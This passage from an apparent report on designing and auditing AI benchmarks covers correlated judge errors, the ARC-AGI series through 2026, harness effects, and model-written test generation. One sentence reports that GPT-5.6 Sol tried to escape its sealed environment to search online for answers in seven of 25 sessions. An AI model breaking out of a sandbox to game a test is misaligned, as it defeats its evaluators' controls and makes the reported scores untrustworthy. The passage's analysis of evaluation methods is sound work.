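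Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. In the Terminal-Bench audit, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agreed closely on the type of fault, with a score of 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they can agree and both be wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models that judged other models' answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the judges provide about as much information as

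n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, which here is only 3.5. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the correlation is higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so buying better checkers does not remove the problem.

Some of this apparent overlap may come from mistakes in the human verdicts. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that three model judges all disagreed with a human vote in 15.8% of comparisons, whereas independent errors would have produced 3.5%. But each comparison had only one voter, and a careless vote would make all three judges look wrong together. These experiments also tested models that judge answers, and errors may be more or less correlated when models look for faults in tasks.

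Shared errors are especially harmful when the checker resembles the models under test. In the version of the cold-store question where the alarm needs an hour above −15 °C and a guard switches it on only at 09:00, a model might overlook the guard and answer 07:10. A checker with the same weakness will also get 07:10 and report that the answer key, 09:00, is wrong. If the designer trusts the report and deletes the task, the benchmark loses one of the few questions that expose the weakness, and the model's score goes up.

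Removing the tasks that an audit flags can raise scores whether those tasks were broken or merely hard, so the rise doesn't prove that the audit worked. For example, average scores rose by about 10 points on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 when Wang and colleagues removed the tasks that their tool had flagged. A person should therefore confirm each fault from the task itself before anyone removes the task. Models can still be right when they dispute an answer key, as they were about several of TheoPhysEval's human solutions.

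It helps to use checkers from several developers, preferably including a developer whose models are not in the ranking. The designer can also measure how much a checker misses by planting known faults, such as a wrong answer or a deleted condition, in copies of sound tasks. Planted faults are probably easier to find than an expert's unstated assumption, so this test will tend to understate how much the checker misses.

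Once a person has confirmed a fault, the designer has to decide what to repair. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to make a database query faster. The tests rejected any change to the database file, but the instructions had not forbidden such changes. Buchanan and colleagues kept the test and added the rule to the instructions. They warn against repairs that leave the underlying fault in place, such as loosening a text match until one particular answer passes. After any repair, the designer should rerun the reference solutions and the deliberately wrong ones, then score every model again. The Terminal-Bench repairs raised some scores by more than 10 points and moved agents by up to three places, so a ranking shouldn't mix scores from before and after a repair.

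## A worked case: the ARC-AGI tests, 2019 to 2026

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a machine learns something new rather than how much it already knows. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the series. Models have beaten all three versions, even though the foundation kept the official test tasks private and, for the third version, set up a studio to invent tasks unlike those it had published.

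### Grid puzzles with a rule of their own

In the first two versions, each task is a puzzle made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. It then gets a new input and must produce the output grid exactly. Suppose that in every example some red squares slide down until they touch a blue line. In the new grid the blue line might run along the left edge, so a solver that only learned to move red squares down would fail.

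The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which reports on the third version and reviews the first two, explains how the puzzles were meant to resist memorisation. Every puzzle has its own rule, so the answer to one doesn't help with the next. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, which makes factual knowledge useless. The foundation also based its official scores on private sets of puzzles.

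These precautions worked for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched combinations of handmade grid operations. Language models grew more than 10,000-fold between then and early 2024, but the best score was still around 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Later in 2024, competitors passed 50% with systems that retrained themselves on each puzzle's examples before answering. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored so high that ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) told readers to revise their intuitions about what AI can do.

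ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format, but its puzzles need more steps, and people take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize also chose puzzles that were harder to solve by trying huge numbers of programs. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, in The Decoder, reports that by July 2026, 16 months after the test's release, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

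### Covering the space of puzzles

The foundation believes that practice made both versions less useful as tests. A developer can ask a model to write more puzzles of the same kind and then solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to the correct ones. The developer can repeat the process with the improved model until it has practised on millions of puzzles. The model still hasn't seen the private puzzles, but nearly all of them now closely resemble puzzles in its training data, so it has little left to work out.

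A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every puzzle chains two different operations from a list of 200, such as "slide until blocked" and "keep the largest shape". There are 39,800 ordered pairs, so a million random practice puzzles would include each pair about 25 times on average. There are about 7.9 million chains of three different operations, so a million practice puzzles would cover only 12% of them, but 50 million would cover more than 99%. Making the puzzles longer, as ARC-AGI-2 did, therefore increases the number of practice puzzles needed but doesn't prevent coverage. Real puzzles aren't built from a fixed list of operations, but a model can also generalise between similar chains, so it may not need to practise them all.

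The foundation's direct evidence comes from its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses. If each number stood for a different one of ten colours, the chance of guessing both would be 1 in 90. The model had almost certainly trained on material about ARC-AGI.

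That is far from proof of the foundation's theory. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and a model could have learned the colours from them or from a program that displays them. The slip doesn't show that Google generated millions of practice puzzles, or how many points such practice would have added. The foundation itself says the coverage may have arisen "either incidentally or intentionally".

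Other results show that practice can raise scores. The team that won the 2025 competition with 24% openly trained a small model on generated puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained on nothing but ARC data, including altered copies of the examples. After about four hours on one processor, it solved roughly 76% of a public test set for ARC-AGI-1, but a single model of this kind scored only 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Familiarity with the format can evidently produce a high score on the first version without any general knowledge, but it isn't enough for every model. The foundation reports that large models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they can't reason before answering, although they have presumably read the same web pages as the models that succeed.

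The foundation concluded that private tasks have to be a different kind of task from any that are public. If they are only unseen examples of a published format, a developer can practise that format.

### Inventing games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, one key rotates a container and another pours paint from it, and the player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce a picture shown in the corner. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

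The games went through four stages. A developer first wrote a description, which the team reviewed before any programming began. The developer then built a prototype for colleagues to play. Next, members of the public tested the game. If enough of them could finish it, it joined the pool of finished games to be sorted into public and private sets. Each developer worked on three or four games at once, because some got stuck while others moved ahead. The studio started with Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too slow and wrote its own engine.

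People had to come up with all 135 games, and thinking of a new game was often harder than building it. The project's rules excluded much of what game designers normally use, including letters, numbers, pictures of real objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Each game had to differ from existing video games and from every other game in the collection. It also needed several mechanics, because a bigger version of the same obstacle, such as a maze enlarged by a program, doesn't demand a new idea.

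Programs helped check the games by playing each one at random for up to a million moves to find crashes and levels that a player could win by luck. The foundation allowed at most one random win in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for the first level, which serves as a tutorial. In the game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

Ten members of the public then tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had no instructions and one attempt per game, and staff asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. It returned the others to their developers, who could watch recordings to see where people got stuck. Overall, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved, so the participation fees alone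 were roughly $56,000 or more.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people out of ten solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. A game that only one person in ten can finish would still pass this check about 26% of the time. Many of the games had six or more solvers, but a designer who wants tasks that most people can do should require more than two solvers out of ten.

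The foundation published only 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games. It uses 55 semi-private ones to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its competition, where the software runs offline. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, had about ten public tasks for every private one. The foundation also made the public games easier and deliberately left out many of the mechanics that appear in the private ones, so a developer who generated a million imitations of the public games would miss much of the test. The drawback is that a model's score on the public games is a poor predictor of its score on the private ones.

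### Checking that two games are different

The foundation compared program lengths to judge whether two games were too alike. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

Suppose the solutions to two games take 400 and 600 lines, or 1,000 in total. If someone writes a 480-line program that solves both, it is 52% shorter and the pair fails. If the best joint program takes 700 lines, it is only 30% shorter and the pair passes.

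This test is more lenient than it looks. The 480-line program solves both games, including the longer one, so the 600-line solution was longer than necessary. If both separate solutions had been as short as possible, any joint program would have needed at least 600 lines, and the pair would have passed even if the shorter game was just a part of the longer one. In practice, the test mainly catches pairs for which somebody finds a general method that the original solutions did not use.

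A stricter test would count the code that the shorter game adds. In the pair that passed, the joint program is only 100 lines longer than the solution to the longer game, so about three quarters of the shorter game's 400-line solution was unnecessary once the longer game had been solved. Some of the overlap may be harmless, such as code for reading the grid, and a designer should leave that out of the count. The 135 games form 9,045 pairs, which is too many to write programs for by hand, so a designer would have to test only the most suspicious pairs or have a model write the programs.

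### Counting moves instead of answers

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a model needs compared with a person who is also playing for the first time. If a person finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for the level is

min(1, h / a)².

The score is the ratio of a person's action count to the model's, squared and capped at 100%. If a person needs 30 actions, a model that needs 60 gets 25%, and one that needs 40 gets 56%. Only actions in the game count, so the model can think or run calculations for any length of time without affecting its score. Squaring the ratio penalises models that find the solution by trying everything.

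Later levels carry more weight. Take a game with five levels, weighted from 1 to 5, in which a model completes the first three. It matches the person on the first level and takes twice as many actions on the next two. Its score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 15%,

even though it finished 60% of the levels. An ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore not the share of games a model can solve, and nobody should compare it directly with a score on the earlier versions.

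The foundation soon adjusted the rule. At launch, h came from the second-best of the ten human players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April it came from roughly the median of the players who had completed the level. The ratio could also now reach 1.15, so a model could make up for a slow level with a fast one, although its total for a game still couldn't exceed 100%. The April report also gives different launch scores. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.25% to 0.50% and overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been first.

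### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

A score of 0.5% is very low even on this strict scale. With five levels per game, a model could earn it by matching the human baseline on the first level of four of the 55 games and completing no other levels.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis in May of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which had also scored under 1%. In the paint game, Opus worked out within six moves which key rotated the container and which poured, but never realised it had to line the container up first. The models also kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 thought ls20 might be Breakout and wasted its moves on a ball and paddle that weren't there. These mistakes are good evidence that the games were new to the models, because what they remembered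 of other games misled them.

Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, about three months after GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. Opus 5 reached 30.2% the same month. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, each from a different harness. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and between moves the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations. The last three rows of the table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the results the foundation announced on December 4.

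| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not given |

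With the adapter, the benchmark is saturated. At its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has learned a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to win. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the human testers were paid about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

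The December results also included those of the foundation's annual competition. ARC Prize allows no internet access during scoring and requires winners to publish their code, which excludes commercial models such as Astra. Tufa Labs, a research group, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing for the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, finished 1.4 points behind among 4,923 teams, according to the initiative's own announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Chen also won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24%. These teams built their systems specifically for ARC, so their scores don't belong in a ranking of general-purpose models.

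### How much the harness explains

In the official runs in July, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its hidden reasoning after every action, so it had a record of its actions but not of the reasons for them. OpenAI switched on two features it already used in its own products, one that retains this reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of cutting it off. According to OpenAI, this tripled the model's score on the public games and reduced its output to a sixth.

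The new score was 38.3%, 25 points above Sol's official score on the public games, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues give as 13.3% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. That official public score is the right baseline for measuring the effect of the two features. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* instead compares the new score with 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for Sol in the official harness, but those two scores came from the semi-private games, which are harder.

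The foundation's figures for Astra allow a cleaner comparison because both harnesses used the semi-private games. The adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort, and from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning switched off. With reasoning off, there should have been no hidden reasoning to preserve, so the larger gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game. Under the Standard harness, Astra also did worse with a little reasoning (17.5%) than with none. Perhaps a model with reasoning switched off writes more of its thinking in its notes, which the harness keeps.

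Whether a harness makes a test unfair depends on what it contains. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on public games the researchers hadn't been given. With the harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one of these games but stayed at 0% on another, so a strategy designed for a few games may or may not carry over to a new one. Chollet distinguishes between harnesses built for the benchmark, like this one, and general features that any customer can use. He accepts the general features as long as testers report the settings and the cost. That seems right, and the human testers could also remember their earlier moves. The Standard harness is still useful because it separates models that would all score close to 100% with an adapter, but it partly measures how well they take notes.

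Letting a model write and run code is a bigger change, since the human testers had nothing comparable. The developer Jeremy Berman put Opus 5 in an ordinary coding environment with no ARC-specific code. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026) reports that the model scored 96.2% on the public games for $540 in total. It wrote 269 programs, including working simulators of nine of the games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in the same set-up, and in seven of its 25 sessions it tried to escape the sealed environment to look for answers online.

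Scores on the public games need particular caution. The harness by Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on them, but it used another model to rerun every game on which it had scored below 80, and kept the better result. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying a person's moves, to show how little such a score can mean.

The adapter can't account for the whole increase, because scores also rose sharply under the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% without it. Without the adapter, Astra scored 62.7%, and its 55-point gain over Sol came from changes to the model.

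### Better reasoning or practice with puzzle games

The foundation credited Opus 5's jump to stronger reasoning. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human efficiency. It also turned some games into algebra, which the testers hadn't seen a model do. Astra went further and kept its notes in its own compact shorthand, with symbols for object positions, the rules and the next steps in its plan.

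The Decoder suggests another explanation. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games and rewarded it for exploring and discovering rules. This would not require a leak of any test task. The foundation's report warns of the same possibility and describes training on generated lookalikes as a form of overfitting. Skill with algebraic notes doesn't rule this out, since practice on puzzle games could teach that too.

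The best evidence that Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score reflects practice on similar games comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, against about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models, but its 43.4 on Witness was statistically level with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on a particular genre of game.

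The difference in gains is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two benchmarks use different scales. On ARC-AGI-3, a model that halves its number of actions can quadruple its score, so a moderate improvement may look very large. The result on the unfamiliar game is stronger evidence, since better general reasoning should have helped most there. But it is only one game, and the drop could be due to chance. Ning also acknowledges that Witness can't show what Anthropic trained on.

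If practice was the main cause, it should have helped less on the private games than on the public ones, because the foundation designed the two sets to be different. Outsiders can't check how different they are. There is also a small risk that the semi-private games leaked, since testers had been sending them to commercial developers' servers since March. Running Astra on the fully private games would be the obvious check, but the competition's rules don't allow it. The competition winners scored above 70% without any such exposure, so a system can learn to play unseen games well. But their systems had plenty of preparation for the format, so their scores don't show how much was due to reasoning and how much to practice either.

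Evidence from outside the benchmark suggests that a real improvement in reasoning is at least part of the explanation. Models solved famous open problems in mathematics during the same months, and practice on puzzle games is unlikely to account for that. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved one of these problems, the cycle double cover conjecture, when it scored 7.8% under the Standard harness, so mathematical ability alone was evidently not enough to do well there.

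The harness accounts for roughly the last 36 points of Astra's score. Reasoning and practice probably both contributed to the rest, but nobody outside the companies can work out how much each contributed. To separate them, a designer could prepare a second private set in a quite different format, with its own human baseline, and keep even the format secret until after the test. Witness comes close to this, but it would need more games to give a firm answer.

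The foundation now plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and goals that a model only has to discover. According to Faisal, the next version will contain tasks that require a model to come up with new ideas.

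## Having models write the tasks

Benchmark designers would like language models to write tasks because new tasks can be expensive to make and quickly mastered. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a studio to make 135 games, and the best models had mastered them by the end of the year. Soohak's problems cost about $480 each, whereas a language model can write a multiple-choice question for half a cent. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) add that software teams need tests built from their own code, which take a lot of effort to build by hand.

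People may also become unable to write or check tasks that are hard for the best models. Models have already found errors in several of the human solutions to TheoPhysEval's physics problems. If a task takes an expert a week to solve, one expert would need about two years to check 100 such tasks independently once.

Programs that generate tasks without a language model also take few resources to run, but a person has to invent each family of tasks. Language models can do more of the work, including choosing the topic and writing the question.

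### Searching for topics that models find hard

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) treats benchmark writing as a search. The designer chooses the properties the benchmark should have and writes a formula to score each one, and a language model looks for topics that score well.

A topic is salient if it matters to people, which for history, economics and science means that its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. Difficulty is the error rate of the best model tested, so it is 0.32 if that model answers 68% of the questions correctly. Separability is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those that older tests predict. If the older tests predict the order A, B, C, D, E and the new test gives C, A, B, D, E, the correlation is 0.7 and the novelty is 0.3. Among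 the salient topics, the search looks for the highest value of

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics at a time and writes 50 questions on each from the relevant Wikipedia articles. A weaker model answers them without access to the articles. GPT-4 Turbo then receives the weaker model's results on each topic and proposes harder topics. After eight rounds, the program scores every topic with the full formula, picks the best one and has GPT-4 Turbo write a few hundred questions on it. A run costs about $15.

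In economics, the best model's error rate was 6% on comparable parts of the older test MMLU and 32% on AutoBencher's questions. Novelty rose from 0.13 to 0.43. Gemini Pro ranked about sixth on the existing economics tests but 16th of 17 on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. When people wrote questions on the topics AutoBencher found, novelty in economics was still 0.34. The surprising rankings therefore came mostly from the topics rather than from GPT-4 Turbo's way of writing.

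This formula measures how novel the results are, not how novel the tasks are. Nearly every model has trained on the most-read Wikipedia articles, so AutoBencher finds gaps in what models remember but does not protect against memorisation.

Wrong answers in the key can also raise the score. If every answer in the key were wrong, every model would fail and the difficulty term alone would be 1, about as much as the economics questions earned from all three terms together (0.43 + 0.32 + 0.26). The articles are partly meant to prevent such errors. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of the answers, or about 7% in history and science. A question with a correct answer can still be of little use. One published example asks for the probability of drawing an odd number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and then an even number from 2, 4, 6 and 8, both of which are certain.

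### Tuning a generator to a target score

*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma et al., 2025) presents BeTaL, in which an ordinary generator produces the tasks and a language model, the designer, chooses the generator's settings. The user sets a goal, such as a test on which a particular target model scores 50%. The designer proposes values based on a description of the settings. The generator then produces a small set of tasks with answers, the target model attempts them, and the designer receives the score and proposes new values. After ten rounds, the system keeps the settings that came closest to the goal.

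For the repair-scheduling task, the designer might start with ten repairs, find that the target model solved only 20% of the tasks, and then try seven repairs. Dsouza and colleagues used three other generators. One creates problems that require a series of arithmetic operations to turn one number into another, one creates problems that involve moving and rotating objects on a board, and one simulates airline customers. They set target success rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

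| Method | Board | Arithmetic | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one attempt without feedback | 45.3 | 28.3 | 23.6 |
| Random search that reuses good settings | 8.4 | 13.1 | 21.3 |
| BeTaL with GPT-5 as designer | 5.3 | 9.0 | 13.2 |

The table shows the average distance from the target in percentage points. Feedback evidently matters a great deal. Dsouza and colleagues report a two- to four-fold improvement over their baselines, but their method's misses are only about 1.5 times smaller than those of the random search. The margins are also wide, at ±12.8 points for the average distance of 5.3. A designer who asks for an airline service test with a target of 50% should expect something like 37% or 63%.

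The generator computes the answers, so they are as reliable as its code. Hitting a target score doesn't show that a test measures anything useful. New instances protect against memorised answers but not against training on similar tasks. Retuning the settings for a stronger model also makes its results hard to compare with older ones, since a score of 50% then refers to different tasks.

Dsouza and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent the settings for the airline test. It suggested several, including how cooperative the customer is, and the researchers programmed the feasible ones. With Claude's settings, the tuned tests came within 2 points of some harder targets but missed easier ones by up to 24 points. The largest miss with the human-designed settings was about 16 points.

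### Agreeing with a human-made test

BenchMaker writes test questions from only a description of the ability to be measured. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) used it with GPT-4o mini to write multiple-choice questions, which cost $0.005 and took 0.38 minutes each. The model checks the question, the reasoning, the options and the answer as it writes them. It then answers its own question several times, as if taking the test. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the two lines of reasoning and keeps the better one.

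The share of attempts that disagree with the answer key also serves as a difficulty rating. This works much better than asking the model how hard a question is. On general-knowledge questions, the ratings from repeated attempts correlated at 0.42 with the error rates of a group of models, compared with 0.09 for the model's opinion. To get harder questions, BenchMaker shows the model its hardest ones so far and asks it to exceed them. To keep the questions varied, it also assigns random attributes to each one and picks the most distinctive of five drafts.

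The main evidence that BenchMaker's questions are valid is that 21 models' scores on them correlated at 0.969 with the same models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a human-made test of general knowledge and reasoning. In an earlier version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues also checked 80 questions by hand. Three had the wrong answer in the key and three had no correct option, a fault rate of 7.5% (95% interval about 3% to 15%). When they added the steps that correct the answers to mathematics questions, models' error rate on the hardest fifth fell from 63% to 52%, so wrong keys had apparently caused part of the original difficulty.

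A correlation of 0.969 is less impressive than it looks, because models that differ greatly in ability are easy to rank. Suppose models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and two tests correlate at 0.97. Predicting a model's score on one test from its score on the other will then typically produce an error of about 5 points. Among similar models, with a standard deviation of only 5 points, errors of that size would reduce the correlation to about 0.7. Someone choosing between two leading models needs to know this lower correlation. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, which analyses more than 40 benchmarks, also finds that choices of method can strongly influence comparisons between benchmarks.

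Agreement with an old test also doesn't show that the new test is free of the old one's faults. If some models were trained heavily on the old format, a new test in the same format may reproduce their advantage. Li and colleagues count close agreement as a defect, and criticise MMLU because its ranking of models has a correlation of 94% with that of an older test. Agreement among models that haven't seen the old test is desirable when a designer wants fresh questions to replace a leaked test, but not when the aim is to learn something new about models.

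Yuan and colleagues argue that BenchMaker doesn't copy MMLU-Pro, because its instructions never mention that test and its vocabulary is different. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a model trained on old test questions may still reword some of them. Using a commercial model also exposes the new tasks, since its developer's servers receive every question and answer. Running an open model on the designer's own computers avoids this.

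### Building the whole benchmark

Newer systems divide the work among several model agents. *BenchAgents* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues) uses separate agents for planning, writing, checking and evaluation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents FLAME, which starts from textbooks chosen by an expert. FLAME removes the exercises so that the model writing the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, can't copy them. The model summarises a chapter and maps how its ideas depend on one another.

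It then constructs the solution before the question, as a chain of steps, each applying something from the chapter to an earlier result, and writes a question that this chain answers. Claude Opus 4.6 checks each step and confirms that the other options are wrong. It sends faulty questions back for repair, and the system drops those that keep failing.

FLAME produced 970 questions on machine learning, 685 on corporate finance and 199 on personal finance for $515. Experts solved a random sample of 202 and found three errors in the answer key, all in machine learning. This error rate of 1.5% (95% interval about 0.3% to 4.3%) is lower than the published estimates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. The experts also solved 88 questions that at least one of the two models had got wrong, and found only two errors in the answer key, so most of the failures were the models' own mistakes.

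Islam and colleagues tested for memorisation by hiding an answer option and asking models to supply it. The models did so much less often than on older benchmarks, as expected for questions that didn't exist when they were trained. But the textbooks used to generate the questions may well have been in the training data, so much of the knowledge being tested may not be new to the models. The researchers also plan to publish the questions, so later models may train on them, but a designer can generate a new set from the same chapters.

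*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds its own source material. The system, first called Benchmark Agent and now BenchHarness, starts from a request, such as one for a test of whether a model can follow one speaker when several talk at once. A planner splits the request into smaller tasks, searches for existing human-labelled datasets, and decides how many items to take from each. An executor turns the material into questions, using tools that generate speech, mix voices or blur images. Given a photo of a German Shepherd labelled with its breed, for example, it looked up the dog's traditional role in herding and wrote a question about reassigning a flock's guards.

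Xiong and colleagues built 16 benchmarks of 200 items each with GPT-6.1 Sol. Human reviewers, helped by the same model, accepted 98.2% of the answers. For six of the benchmarks, the researchers compared the new questions with the original tasks for the same material. Models scored 80% to 100% on the originals and 6 to 73 points lower on the new questions. The drop doesn't measure how much the models had memorised, because the new questions also test different and often harder things.

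Shahidi and colleagues' Benchmark Factory, which is separate from Yuan and colleagues' system, builds coding tests from changes Meta's programmers have made to the company's software. An agent selects the changes, tries the resulting tasks on models of known relative strength, and revises the selection until the benchmark passes a set of automatic checks. When the researchers tested these checks, a deliberately trivial benchmark and five broken scoring programs all failed them. When they shuffled the models' labels so that there was no true ranking to find, at most 1.4% of random redraws passed.

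They describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient for a valid benchmark. Checks that rely on a known ranking could also reject a valid benchmark if a usually weaker model really is better at its tasks, which a company might want to find out.

### Writing a question that the writer can't answer

A model that writes a question usually has to supply the answer too. The answer key may be wrong if the model can't work out the answer, and a stronger model can probably answer any question that it can. Li and colleagues concluded that a model without help can't write questions beyond its own ability. When they took away the question writer's Wikipedia articles, the best models answered every economics question correctly and the median model got 95%. Newer models still have this problem. GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 91.5% and 98.5% on the seven image benchmarks that it had built for Xiong and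 colleagues.

FLAME shows that a model can write questions it can't answer. Its writer and checker were among the 12 models that took the tests, and the best score was only 72% in machine learning and 50% in personal finance. The models had the chapter and a solution built step by step while writing the questions, but not while taking the tests. Other advantages for the writer can work the same way, but each is suited to testing only some abilities.

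| Advantage of the writer | Abilities it can test | Abilities it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| A document | Remembering or finding facts | Discovering what no document contains |
| A planted solution | Searching, solving puzzles, finding faults | Solving problems that nobody can build from the answer |
| Tools | Calculating or translating unaided | Working with the same tools |
| More computing time | Solving problems slightly above the writer's usual level | Solving problems that the writer consistently gets wrong |
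| A mechanical verifier | Writing proofs and programs, improving known results | Judgement, taste, choosing what to study |

AutoBencher's articles are an example of the first advantage, which disappears if the test-taker can find the same article by searching the web. The advantage lasts longer with a private document, but the question must then be answerable from something the test-taker has.

Planting a solution relies on problems that are easier to create than to solve. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3233 takes one step, but finding 53 from 3233 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 16 divisions. Similarly, in BeTaL's arithmetic task, the generator applies a series of operations and the model has to find a series that gives the same result. A writer can also put a bug in a working program and ask the model to find it.

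The gap in difficulty between creating a task and solving it can be too large. Multiplying two primes of several hundred digits is still instant, but no published method can factor the product in a reasonable time on existing computers, so every model would score zero. The gap can also be smaller than planned if the solver finds a shortcut. Some of BeTaL's arithmetic tasks had trivial solutions, and on that generator BeTaL missed its target difficulty by the most when the target was hardest.

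The model that wrote AutoBencher's math questions used Python to compute the answers, while the tested models had to answer without it. That can be a fair test of mental arithmetic, but it is weak evidence about a model that normally runs code.

A model that writes tasks can use extra computing time to answer each question repeatedly and take the majority answer, as BenchMaker does. If the model is right 60% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, the majority of 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Repetition therefore makes a fairly reliable model much more reliable, but it also makes a misconception look certain.

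If a program can verify the answer, the model writing the task doesn't need to know it. The model can ask for a proof that a computer can check, or for a schedule shorter than the best one known. A weak model could test a far stronger one this way. But the writer may not know whether the task is possible, so the tester learns little from a failure, as with unsolved problems. The program also can't check whether the question was worth asking.

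These advantages don't help much with inventing a new *kind* of task. Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method, and the models' attempts fell far short of the human method. This suggests that people are still most needed for inventing new kinds of tasks.

### Comparing models as test writers

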